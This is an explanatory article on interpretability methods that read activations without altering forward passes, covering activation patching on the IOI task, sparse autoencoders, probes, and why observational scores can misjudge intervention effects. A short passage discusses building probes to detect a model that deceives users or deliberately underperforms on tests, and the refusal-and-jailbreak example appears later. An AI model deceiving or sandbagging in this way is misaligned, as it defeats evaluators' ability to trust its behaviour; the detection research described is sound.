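# Interpretability methods without forward-pass interventions as cheap substitutes for activation patching

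## What it means to read activations rather than change them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody designs the procedure those weights implement, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. They can run the network on some text, record the internal values it produces (its activations), and study them. They can also change an activation partway through a run, let the rest of the network recompute, and see what happens to the output. This deliberate change is called an intervention. The best-known kind is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had on a different prompt.

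*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that each intervention typically needs its own run, so testing every component of a large model can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Intervention-free methods draw their conclusions from unaltered runs, and one recorded run can be used to answer many questions. The concern with these methods is that an internal value can accompany a behaviour without producing it.

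### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and adds a second vector for the token's position. The total is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Researchers have done much of the field's detailed work on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each.

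After the last layer, the network rescales the stream (a step called layer norm) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. One run from tokens to logits is a forward pass. Since each component only adds to the stream, the final logits are, apart from the rescaling, a sum of contributions from individual components. Several of the methods below depend on this.

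### Patching one prompt, step by step

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used to study GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

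Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, with the right name scoring higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, presumably because there "Mary" must have a higher logit than every other token, not just "John".

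Patching also needs a contrast prompt, which differs from the original in one key detail. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make one by swapping the second occurrence of the repeated name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John". The procedure takes three forward passes (the logits here are invented):

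1. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations. "Mary" gets a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5, a difference of 3.5.
2. In the contrast run, the network processes the altered prompt. "Mary" gets 12.8 and "John" 15.8, a difference of −3.0.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with its stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that head recomputes. "Mary" gets 14.0 and "John" 14.4, a difference of −0.4.

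The normalised patch score expresses the third result as a fraction of the distance between the other two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}} = \frac{-0.4-(-3.0)}{3.5-(-3.0)} = 0.4$$

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original behaviour. Patching this head alone moves the output 40% of the way back to the original. Repeating the third step for all 144 heads shows which ones matter.

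Patching can also copy activations from the contrast run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that copying clean values into the contrast run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying contrast values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

A patch score always depends on the difference between two particular prompts, so the choice of contrast prompt matters as much as the direction. Both prompts above contain two names, a store and a drink. A head that only encodes "the next word is a name" therefore has much the same value in both runs and scores about zero, even if it is useful. A contrast prompt in which no name occurs twice would pick out components that respond to repetition, and one with entirely new names would pick out more of the components involved.

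Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to a probability because it suits a network whose components add their outputs together. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference adds 2 whatever the other components do. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

### Ablation, steering and circuits

Ablation removes an activation, whereas patching replaces it with a specific alternative. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's average level. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John, which preserves the information that a head is outputting a name but not which name it is. A third option takes the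 replacement from another input, which makes ablation the same operation as patching, used for a slightly different purpose.

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to push the output a particular way. For example, adding a vector associated with "Mary" to the residual stream at the last token might raise the "Mary" logit. That would show that the direction can change the output, but not whether the network relied on it in its ordinary run.

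Researchers combine interventions on single components to support claims about circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which picks "Mary" in the example above, has 26 attention heads, in three main groups. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) use this signal to steer attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

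Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) overwrite every connection outside the circuit with its value on a contrast prompt, then compare the output probabilities with those of the intact model.

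*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. Under this definition, whether a subgraph is a circuit depends on the result of an intervention. A method without interventions can therefore propose a circuit, possibly the right one, but cannot confirm that it meets the definition.

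### How dictionary learning reads an activation

Reading activations requires choosing a unit to read, and single neurons are a poor choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

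Dictionary learning tries to recover those directions. Researchers train a second model to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and the usual choice for this second model is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has two parts. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of feature strengths **f**, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of **x**:

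$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training learns the matrices W and the offsets **b**. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be entirely off. Each column of the decoder matrix is one direction in the dictionary, and a dictionary feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. The dictionary often has many more directions than the activation vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion recorded activations to decompose 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features.

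Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few features. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose there is one feature, its correct strength is 1, and λ is also 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½, so the autoencoder gives half the true strength even though f = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduce this "shrinkage" by separating the decision about which features are on from the estimate of how strong they are. *Position* (2025) describes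 another variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a two-part loss, for reconstruction and sparsity, on the activations of small language models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains for both.

Training produces a numbered list of features without names. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads texts on which it is strongly active and describes what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Where its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script. To check labels in bulk, they had the language model Claude write an explanation of each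 feature from examples, then use only that explanation to predict how active the feature would be on tokens Claude had not seen. They scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The score measures only how accurately the label describes what activates a feature, and it can mislead even about that. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset supplied the example texts. More importantly, an SAE gets no information about what the network does with an activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that its features could in theory reflect only structure in the training data and be irrelevant to the network's function. They addressed this concern partly by training an SAE on a network with shuffled weights, which produced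 features that were much harder to interpret, and partly by intervening. Removing the Arabic feature hurt the prediction of Arabic text, and when they held a feature at a high value, the network's output matched that feature's label.

### Sorting methods by what they use

How much an intervention-free method could tell about a mechanism depends largely on what information goes into it.

| Information used | Typical methods | What they give for the IOI prompt |
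|---|---|---|
| Activations alone | Feature activations, probes | Which features are on, and whether the repetition of "John" is recoverable from the stream |
| Activations and weights | Logit lens, direct logit attribution | How much each component adds directly to the logit difference |
| Gradients | Attribution patching | An estimate of many patch scores at once |
| Interventions | Patching, ablation, steering | The measured change in output |

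A probe is a simple model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict a property or an output from activations. For IOI, one could record the residual stream at the last token of several thousand sentences, label each sentence with the name that occurs twice, and train a probe to recover the label. High accuracy would show that the information is present at that point, but not that any later layer uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probing only to generate hypotheses. Feature activations have the same limitation, but nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

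Adding the weights gets further, because the weights fix what later components will do with a vector. Take the additive structure of the residual stream. If **a**_c is the vector that component c adds at the last token position, and **u** stands for a name's row or column in the unembedding matrix, then

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) \approx \sum_c \mathbf{a}_c \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{John}})$$

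Direct logit attribution splits a logit into terms, each of which is one component's direct contribution. Computing them takes only the recorded run and some multiplication. The split is approximate because of the layer norm, whose scaling researchers usually hold fixed. The logit lens is a related method that applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the network, to see which tokens already score highest.

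The weights can also show what a head would do on inputs it has not been run on. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position and multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a Name Mover Head writes, then by the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that these heads copy names, and it doesn't require altering a forward pass.

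Direct attribution misses influence that passes through other components. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads matter because they change where the Name Mover Heads attend, but the sum above attributes the result to the Name Mover Heads. Some newer methods try to trace this indirect influence too. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe one, ACC++, which follows the flow of information in a single forward pass by decomposing the matrices that determine where each head attends.

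Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each activation, and attribution patching uses them to estimate the effect of a full-sized patch. The method technically counts as intervention-free because no activation changes during the run. But it estimates the result of an intervention, which makes it a natural alternative to the other low-compute methods and is a reason to list it in a separate row.

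### Cases on the border

Some procedures that look like reading turn out to involve interventions. The most common is "loss recovered", a standard score for the quality of an SAE. The squared reconstruction error is a pure reading: it compares two vectors and leaves the network alone. Loss recovered goes further, by inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the forward pass in place of the true activation and letting the network continue. If CE is the network's average prediction error (cross-entropy), the score is

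$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{reconstruction}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the zero run replaces the activation with zeros. Both the numerator and the denominator come from altered runs. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss with a dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% with their largest.

The percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the error is 3.0 in the clean run, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros (again invented numbers). The score is then 90%. If the baseline instead replaces the activation with its average, and the error is 5.0, the same SAE scores 75%. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average for roughly this reason, arguing that zeros can destabilise the network and exaggerate the damage from ablation.

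One can also report the raw rise in error without a baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for nine models and finds rises from 0.080 nats per prediction for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). So a dictionary with a published score of this kind already has some interventional evidence behind it, but that evidence concerns the dictionary as a whole and doesn't show which features matter for choosing "Mary".

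Patchscopes translate an activation into words by inserting it into a second forward pass, on a prompt designed to make the model describe it. This patches the second pass, so Patchscopes count as an intervention even though their purpose is to read the activation. Comparing activations on an IOI prompt and its contrast prompt is intervention-free, because the researcher changes only the input and both forward passes run unaltered.

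### Two things an evaluation might check

Evaluating with little compute can mean checking an explanation of a mechanism or checking a property of the model. A method could fail badly at one and still be adequate for the other.

An explanation of a network might claim that S-Inhibition Heads stop the Name Mover Heads from attending to "John". Sharkey and colleagues would validate such a claim by testing whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, and the predictions that distinguish it from rival explanations mostly concern altered networks. If the claim is right, ablating the S-Inhibition Heads should return some of the Name Movers' attention to "John". A substitute for activation patching would therefore have to predict the results of interventions that nobody has run: which heads get high patch scores, in roughly what order, and how much of the logit difference remains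 when everything outside the proposed circuit is removed.

Some of those results look hard to get from an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues found Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over the copying only when the regular Name Movers are ablated. In an intact network they do not normally do that job, so there is little for a reading method to pick up. (One could reply that an explanation of the intact network need not cover what happens after damage. In that case the dispute is about what patching ought to measure, and the cheap method is only caught up in it.)

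A method that only reads activations can be less accurate if it selects candidates to confirm by patching than if it replaces patching. A false positive then wastes one patch. Missing a component is worse, because nobody will go back and test it.

Checking a property of the model is a different task. It means predicting behaviour on new inputs, such as whether the model will fail on a given prompt, deliberately underperform on a test, or deceive a user. An accurate prediction is useful even if nobody knows the mechanism. The IOI failures in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* are a convenient example because the answer to each prompt is a single token, so it is easy to see whether the model got it right. Deception is harder to check because it may not show up in the output of any test that the evaluators think to run.

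Sharkey and colleagues argue that shallow, correlational descriptions could still be useful for this purpose. It may be difficult to tell a feature that merely detects deceptive behaviour from a mechanism that causes it, but a method that flags both will still catch the mechanism. It will also raise false alarms, which someone has to investigate. A more serious danger is that a correlation holds in the data used to build the detector but fails elsewhere. This risk is considerable when activations have thousands of dimensions in which accidental patterns can be found. A probe that responds to a by-product of deception works as well as one that responds to the cause as long as the by-product keeps appearing, so it is most important to evaluate probes on data that differ from the training set in the ways deployment data are likely to.

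## Theory: can activations alone reveal the effect of an intervention?

Recording more activations doesn't necessarily show which of them produce a behaviour, because the recordings may never include the change a researcher wants to test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows when this happens and how far it misleads people who pick dictionary features by their activations.

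Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical method selected 39 features whose activations helped to predict the model's answers to such prompts. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They chose the example afterwards, under a rule that guaranteed such a contrast, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

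### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal inference has a standard three-level hierarchy of questions, which Judea Pearl sets out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association questions are about what seeing one thing suggests about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody changes something. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already occurred would have gone if something had been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the difference between the last two with a headache: "Will aspirin cure it?" is an intervention question, while "Was it the aspirin that stopped it?" is a counterfactual one. Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to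 occur, and intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x.

A complete causal model determines the answers to questions at all three levels, but many different models share the same associations. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats the step from a higher level to a lower one as a kind of projection, which discards information, so the step can't generally be reversed. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits the formal result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, to 2022 work by Bareinboim and colleagues.

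Observations alone do not generally reveal the effect of an intervention. In medicine or economics, the usual obstacle is a hidden common cause. A neural network need not have one, because a researcher can record every activation at a given layer, at every token position, and the output depends on nothing else that varies. Guo and colleagues identify a different obstacle. Natural prompts may never move the activations in the direction of the intervention, so even many recordings may not reveal how the output would respond to it.

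### Two ways to predict the effect of an edit

Let H be the activations at one layer across a prompt, and let F(H) be the output of interest, which Guo and colleagues define as the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H), so the rest of the network receives H + Δ(H). Steering adds the same multiple of a feature's direction **d** on every prompt. Zero-ablation subtracts z**d**, where z is the feature's strength, so its edit varies with the prompt and is zero where the feature is off.

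The first-order effect of the intervention is the expected product of edit and gradient:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient ∇F lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. If an edit moves one entry by 0.5 and the output rises by 0.2 per unit of that entry, the first-order effect is 0.1. This estimate is accurate for small edits, but larger ones can move the activation to a region where the slope is different. Attribution patching uses the same gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute.

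A linear probe gives a rival prediction from recordings alone. Take the score s = **d**ᵀ**h**, where **h** is the activation at the last token, and fit a straight line to the outputs Y that accompany each score. The slope of the line is the probe coefficient β, and multiplying it by the average change in score that the edit causes gives the probe-implied change:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{cov}(s, Y)}{\text{Var}(s)}, \qquad \rho(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}[\text{change in } s] \cdot \beta$$

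Few researchers rank features by exactly β, but some of the measures they do use are rescaled versions of it. For a given feature and output, rescaling β gives the correlation or, when the output has two classes, the difference between class averages.

### Why the same observations fit any effect

Suppose a researcher has recorded two prompts whose activations are (1, 2) and (3, 2), with outputs 0.2 and 0.8. The second entry is 2 in both prompts, so the recordings can't show how the output depends on it. The formula 0.2 + 0.3(x₁ − 1) + t(x₂ − 2) fits both prompts for every value of t. An intervention that raises the second entry by 1 would change the output by t, which could be 0, 5 or −5.

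Proposition 1 in the paper generalises this. Let V be the span of the observed activation differences, meaning every direction that one can build by scaling and adding differences between recorded activations. Let **ū** be the average edit. If **ū** lies even partly outside V, then the same observations are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign:

$$\bar{u} \notin V \;\Rightarrow\; \{\alpha_G(\Delta) : G \in \mathcal{F},\; G = F \text{ on all observed activations}\} = \mathbb{R}$$

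Here 𝓕 is the class of candidate response functions, and α_G is the first-order effect if G is the true response. The class must contain smooth functions and be closed under adding linear terms.

The proof adds a term to the response that is zero on all observed data. Take a vector **ζ** at right angles to V and any observed activation **x**₁, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

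For an observed **x**, the difference **x** − **x**₁ lies in V, so the extra term is zero and the two responses agree. Away from the data, they can differ. The gradient of the new response is ∇F + **ζ** everywhere, which shifts the first-order effect by **ū**ᵀ**ζ**. If **ζ** is t times the component of **ū** orthogonal to V, the shift is t times the squared length of that component, and t can be any positive or negative number.

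Every statistic that depends only on the recordings is the same under both responses, including correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients. A feature's label is also the same, since annotators write it from the texts that activate the feature. The full effect of the edit shifts by the same amount as its first-order approximation, so the problem isn't caused by the approximation. Assuming that the response is smooth doesn't help either, because the added term is linear and F and F_ζ therefore have identical curvature.

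Guo and colleagues give an example in which activations have the form (X, X), with two coordinates that are always equal. The output depends only on the second coordinate, and the probe reads only the first. If X takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are also 1, 2 and 3. The probe fits them perfectly with a slope of 1, so it predicts that steering the first coordinate up by 1 will raise the output by 1. The real effect is 0, because the output does not depend on that coordinate.

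The observed differences all point along (1, 1), while the edit points along (1, 0), so Proposition 1 applies. Several networks would leave exactly the same recordings:

| Output computed by the network | Output when both coordinates equal X | Probe's prediction | Effect of adding 1 to the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | X | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | X | 1 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | X | 1 | 3 |
| −4x₁ + 5x₂ | X | 1 | −4 |

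For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the coordinates could be two directions that both record which name occurs twice, with later heads using only one of them. A probe would succeed equally well on either direction.

More data helps if it includes prompts on which the coordinates differ. A single such prompt would rule out most of the table. But an edit can lie inside V and still have an undetermined effect. Suppose the observed activations form the unit circle in a plane. Their differences span the whole plane, yet adding t(x₁² + x₂² − 1) to the response changes its slope outwards from the circle without changing its values on the circle. Observation can therefore also fail when the condition in Proposition 1 doesn't hold.

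Observation does reveal the effects of edits that produce activations already recorded on another prompt. For example, replacing all of a layer's activations with those from a contrast prompt of the same length would produce the contrast prompt's output, so there is no need to run that patch. Activation patching is informative because it replaces one component and leaves the others as they were, a combination that may not occur on any natural prompt.

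### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

Once gradients are available, Guo and colleagues can split the gap between the probe-implied change and the first-order effect exactly. Let **γ** be the average gradient and **β**⋆ the slope from regressing the output on all the activations at once. Let **v** be the pattern of activation change that normally accompanies the probe's predicted change in score. In the two-coordinate example the probe reads only the first coordinate, but both rise together, so **v** is (1, 1). Then

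$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v^\top(\beta_\star - \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{u})^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta - \bar{u})^\top(\nabla F - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

The omitted-variable term explains the whole error in the two-coordinate example. The natural pattern is (1, 1), the edit is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0, 1), so the term equals 1. The term is zero when the edit matches the natural pattern, or when the difference between them does not affect the output. In practice, it often arises from token positions. For example, a probe that reads only the last token does not account for an edit made earlier in the prompt.

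The Stein residual can arise when the response is curved. Suppose a single activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The probe fits a straight line through these two points, which has slope 1, so it predicts a change of 1 per unit of steering. The slope of the curve is 3x², which is 3 at both points, so the first-order effect is 3 per unit. The residual is zero if the response is linear, or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction.

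The edit-gradient covariance matters when the edit is large on the same prompts where the output is most sensitive. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but generally not for ablation. Guo and colleagues give the example of an activation x that is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, with an output of x²/4. Ablation changes the activation by 0 and −2, and the gradients are 0 and 1 respectively, so the first-order effect averages −1. The line through the data has slope ½ and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts −½.

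In this last example, however, the probe correctly predicts the effect of the ablation. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and doesn't change it on the others, so the average effect is −½. The probe gets this right because the ablation ends at an activation the researcher has already observed, and the probe's straight line passes through both the starting and ending points. The first-order effect is twice too large because it extrapolates from the steepest point. A large gap between the two predictions therefore doesn't show that the probe is wrong, and checking whether it is requires performing the intervention.

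### How large the errors were in four models

Guo and colleagues did this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one sparse autoencoder (SAE) at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, naming antonyms, two-digit subtraction and IOI. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects. They grouped prompts by task, correct answer and length, and compared prompts only within a group. When they pooled the prompts instead, differences between groups made up a median of 63 to 82% of the coefficient, so a probe would mostly detect which answer was correct.

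The candidate features came from FDFI, a method that scores how much each feature contributes to predicting the output while accounting for correlations between features. FDFI selected the 39 features in the "Turkish" example.

| Model | Median first-order effect, as % of probe coefficient | Correct sign for ablations: gradient / probe | Correlation with actual ablation effects: gradient / probe |
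|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 0.97 / 0.42 |

In the first column, probes appear to exaggerate effects by a factor of 20 to 35. Part of this is sampling noise, because coefficients estimated from a few prompts per group can be large by chance. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equals the first-order effect and only noise separates the estimate from it. Even then, the median ratio of effect to estimated coefficient was only 7 to 23%, depending on the model. The observed ratios were lower than all 20,000 simulated medians, so the gap is real, but it is only about two to five times what noise alone would produce. The evidence is weaker for individual features, where they could reject a gap of zero for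 227 of 756 feature-task pairs.

In the main steering test, a close match between first-order and actual effects was almost guaranteed, because a derivative should predict the effect of a tiny step. The steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of one percent, and the median ratio between the two effects was 1.000 to 1.001. The ablation results in the table are a better test of gradients because the experimenters didn't choose the size of the edit to suit the approximation.

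The sign comparison understates the probes' accuracy. They get only 17 to 35% of signs right, below the 50% expected from guessing, because a prediction of zero counts as wrong and the probe reads only the last token. It predicts exactly zero for any feature that is inactive there, however much that feature matters earlier in the prompt. Excluding pairs where either prediction was negligible, the probe agreed in sign with the average first-order effect for 217 of 331 pairs. That is about two thirds, which is better than chance but still poor. The correlations in the last column are a fairer measure, and by that measure gradients still do better on every model.

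Guo and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all token positions, which reduced the share of pairs for which the probe did not respond to the edit from between 9 and 53% to at most 2%. The averaged probes still overestimated the first-order effect, which was typically 6 to 30% of what they predicted. On the three larger models, they also got the sign wrong at least as often as before.

The paper also reports that the median steering edit lies more than 99.9% outside the span of the observed differences. This confirms that Proposition 1 applies to the experiment, but it is weak evidence about language models, because almost any direction would fall outside that span. No group contained more than eleven prompts, so the observed differences could span at most ten dimensions, while the activation has between 768 and 4,096 entries at each token. Differences among millions of varied prompts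 could span many more dimensions, and the paper doesn't establish how much of the space natural text covers.

Gradient estimates also become less reliable as the intervention gets larger. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest observed activation, the first-order estimate was wrong by more than half for 4 to 24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half for 65 to 74%. The larger steps changed the model's top answer in 30 to 68% of cases, compared with 5 to 22% for the smaller ones, so the estimate is less reliable for the interventions that more often change behaviour. Even at the larger size, the gradient estimate was closer to the actual effect than the probe coefficient was for at least 95% of pairs.

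For someone who wants to choose features rather than predict exact effects, the most relevant test compared selection rules. The experimenters used each rule to pick up to ten features per task, then ablated the whole set on prompts not used in the gradient-based selection. Gradient-selected sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than FDFI sets in 23 of the 28. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the FDFI sets had the larger average effect, about 0.72 standard deviations against 0.51, and the confidence interval for the overall comparison included zero.

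FDFI uses only recordings, so Proposition 1 applies to it. Yet on one reasonable reading of the data, it selected features about as well as gradients did, even though the comparison favoured gradients because the gradient rule explicitly searches for sets with a large effect on the output. The proposition rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible response function, but in trained networks, features that vary with the answer may quite often help to produce it. How often they do is an empirical question, and these results suggest that it depends heavily on the observational statistic used.

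### Matching claims to evidence

In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that researchers should state which level of the causal hierarchy a claim belongs to and support it with evidence from at least that level.

Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that they affect refusal under the tested conditions. That doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal). To make a counterfactual claim,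 the researcher has to take one jailbreak that succeeded and say which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it.

On this classification, SAE features and their labels provide associational evidence, while patching and ablation provide interventional evidence. *Position* therefore ranks patching above intervention-free methods, but doesn't treat it as sufficient for every claim researchers make about circuits. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that one route is enough to produce it. Other routes might also produce it, as the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 do when the regular Name Mover Heads are missing.

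The paper includes a pilot study of how often published claims overstate their evidence. It covers 186 claims in 50 papers, mostly annotated by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5%) used language that could imply a higher level than the method supports. Of these, 76 were one level too high, typically because they described an intervention in counterfactual terms, and 23 were two levels too high, such as a probing result reported as what a model "encodes". Overstatement was more common among claims based on observation alone (at least 23 of 36) than among those based on interventions (at most 76 of 150).

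The 53.5% figure is uncertain. When the experimenters reran the annotation with a fixed prompt, the same model found gaps in 41.9% of claims, and seven other models found them in 34 to 66%. Much depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. The annotators' instructions classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's checklist for practitioners lists "X encodes Y" under association. The paper describes the study as a measure of how readers might misunderstand the wording, and warns against citing it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

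How far the top level applies to neural networks is also debatable. Counterfactuals are difficult in medicine because a patient can't be treated again under identical conditions, but a network with fixed weights and a fixed prompt can be rerun exactly, with one activation altered and everything else computed as before. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a fully specified causal model supports counterfactual reasoning, and a network's own computation seems to be such a model. *Position* argues that standard patching lacks a structural model of what to hold fixed, but it also lists as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Rerunning the network seems adequate for questions about a particular activation on a particular prompt. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised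 the request as harmful", because someone must first establish which activations correspond to the recognition.

Some researchers already distinguish association from intervention. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) selects features associated with successful reasoning and describes this step as observational. It then tests the features by intervention. Activating them should improve reasoning in the weaker language, suppressing them should harm it in the stronger one, and intervening on random features should have neither effect.

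Another objection is that none of this matters if a method works. *Position* attributes a similar view to Nanda and colleagues, that interpretability methods should be judged by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. *Position* replies that success on a task is evidence about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail later. The same problem arises in the two-coordinate example, where a detector built on the unused coordinate works only while both coordinates move together.

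### What weights and assumptions can add

Proposition 1 treats everything after the recorded layer as unknown. This fairly describes a method that uses only activations, but a researcher with the model's weights knows the response function exactly. In the two-coordinate example, anyone who inspected the weights would see that the output depends on x₂ but not x₁. The four networks in the table produce identical recordings but have different weights.

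The theorem therefore doesn't limit direct logit attribution or methods that follow connections between features through the weights. It doesn't limit gradients either, which is why Guo and colleagues could use them as the remedy. In principle, the weights and an unaltered run are enough to calculate the result of any patch, because the patched run is itself computed from them. The practical question is how much of that calculation these methods can skip or approximate before their answers become unreliable.

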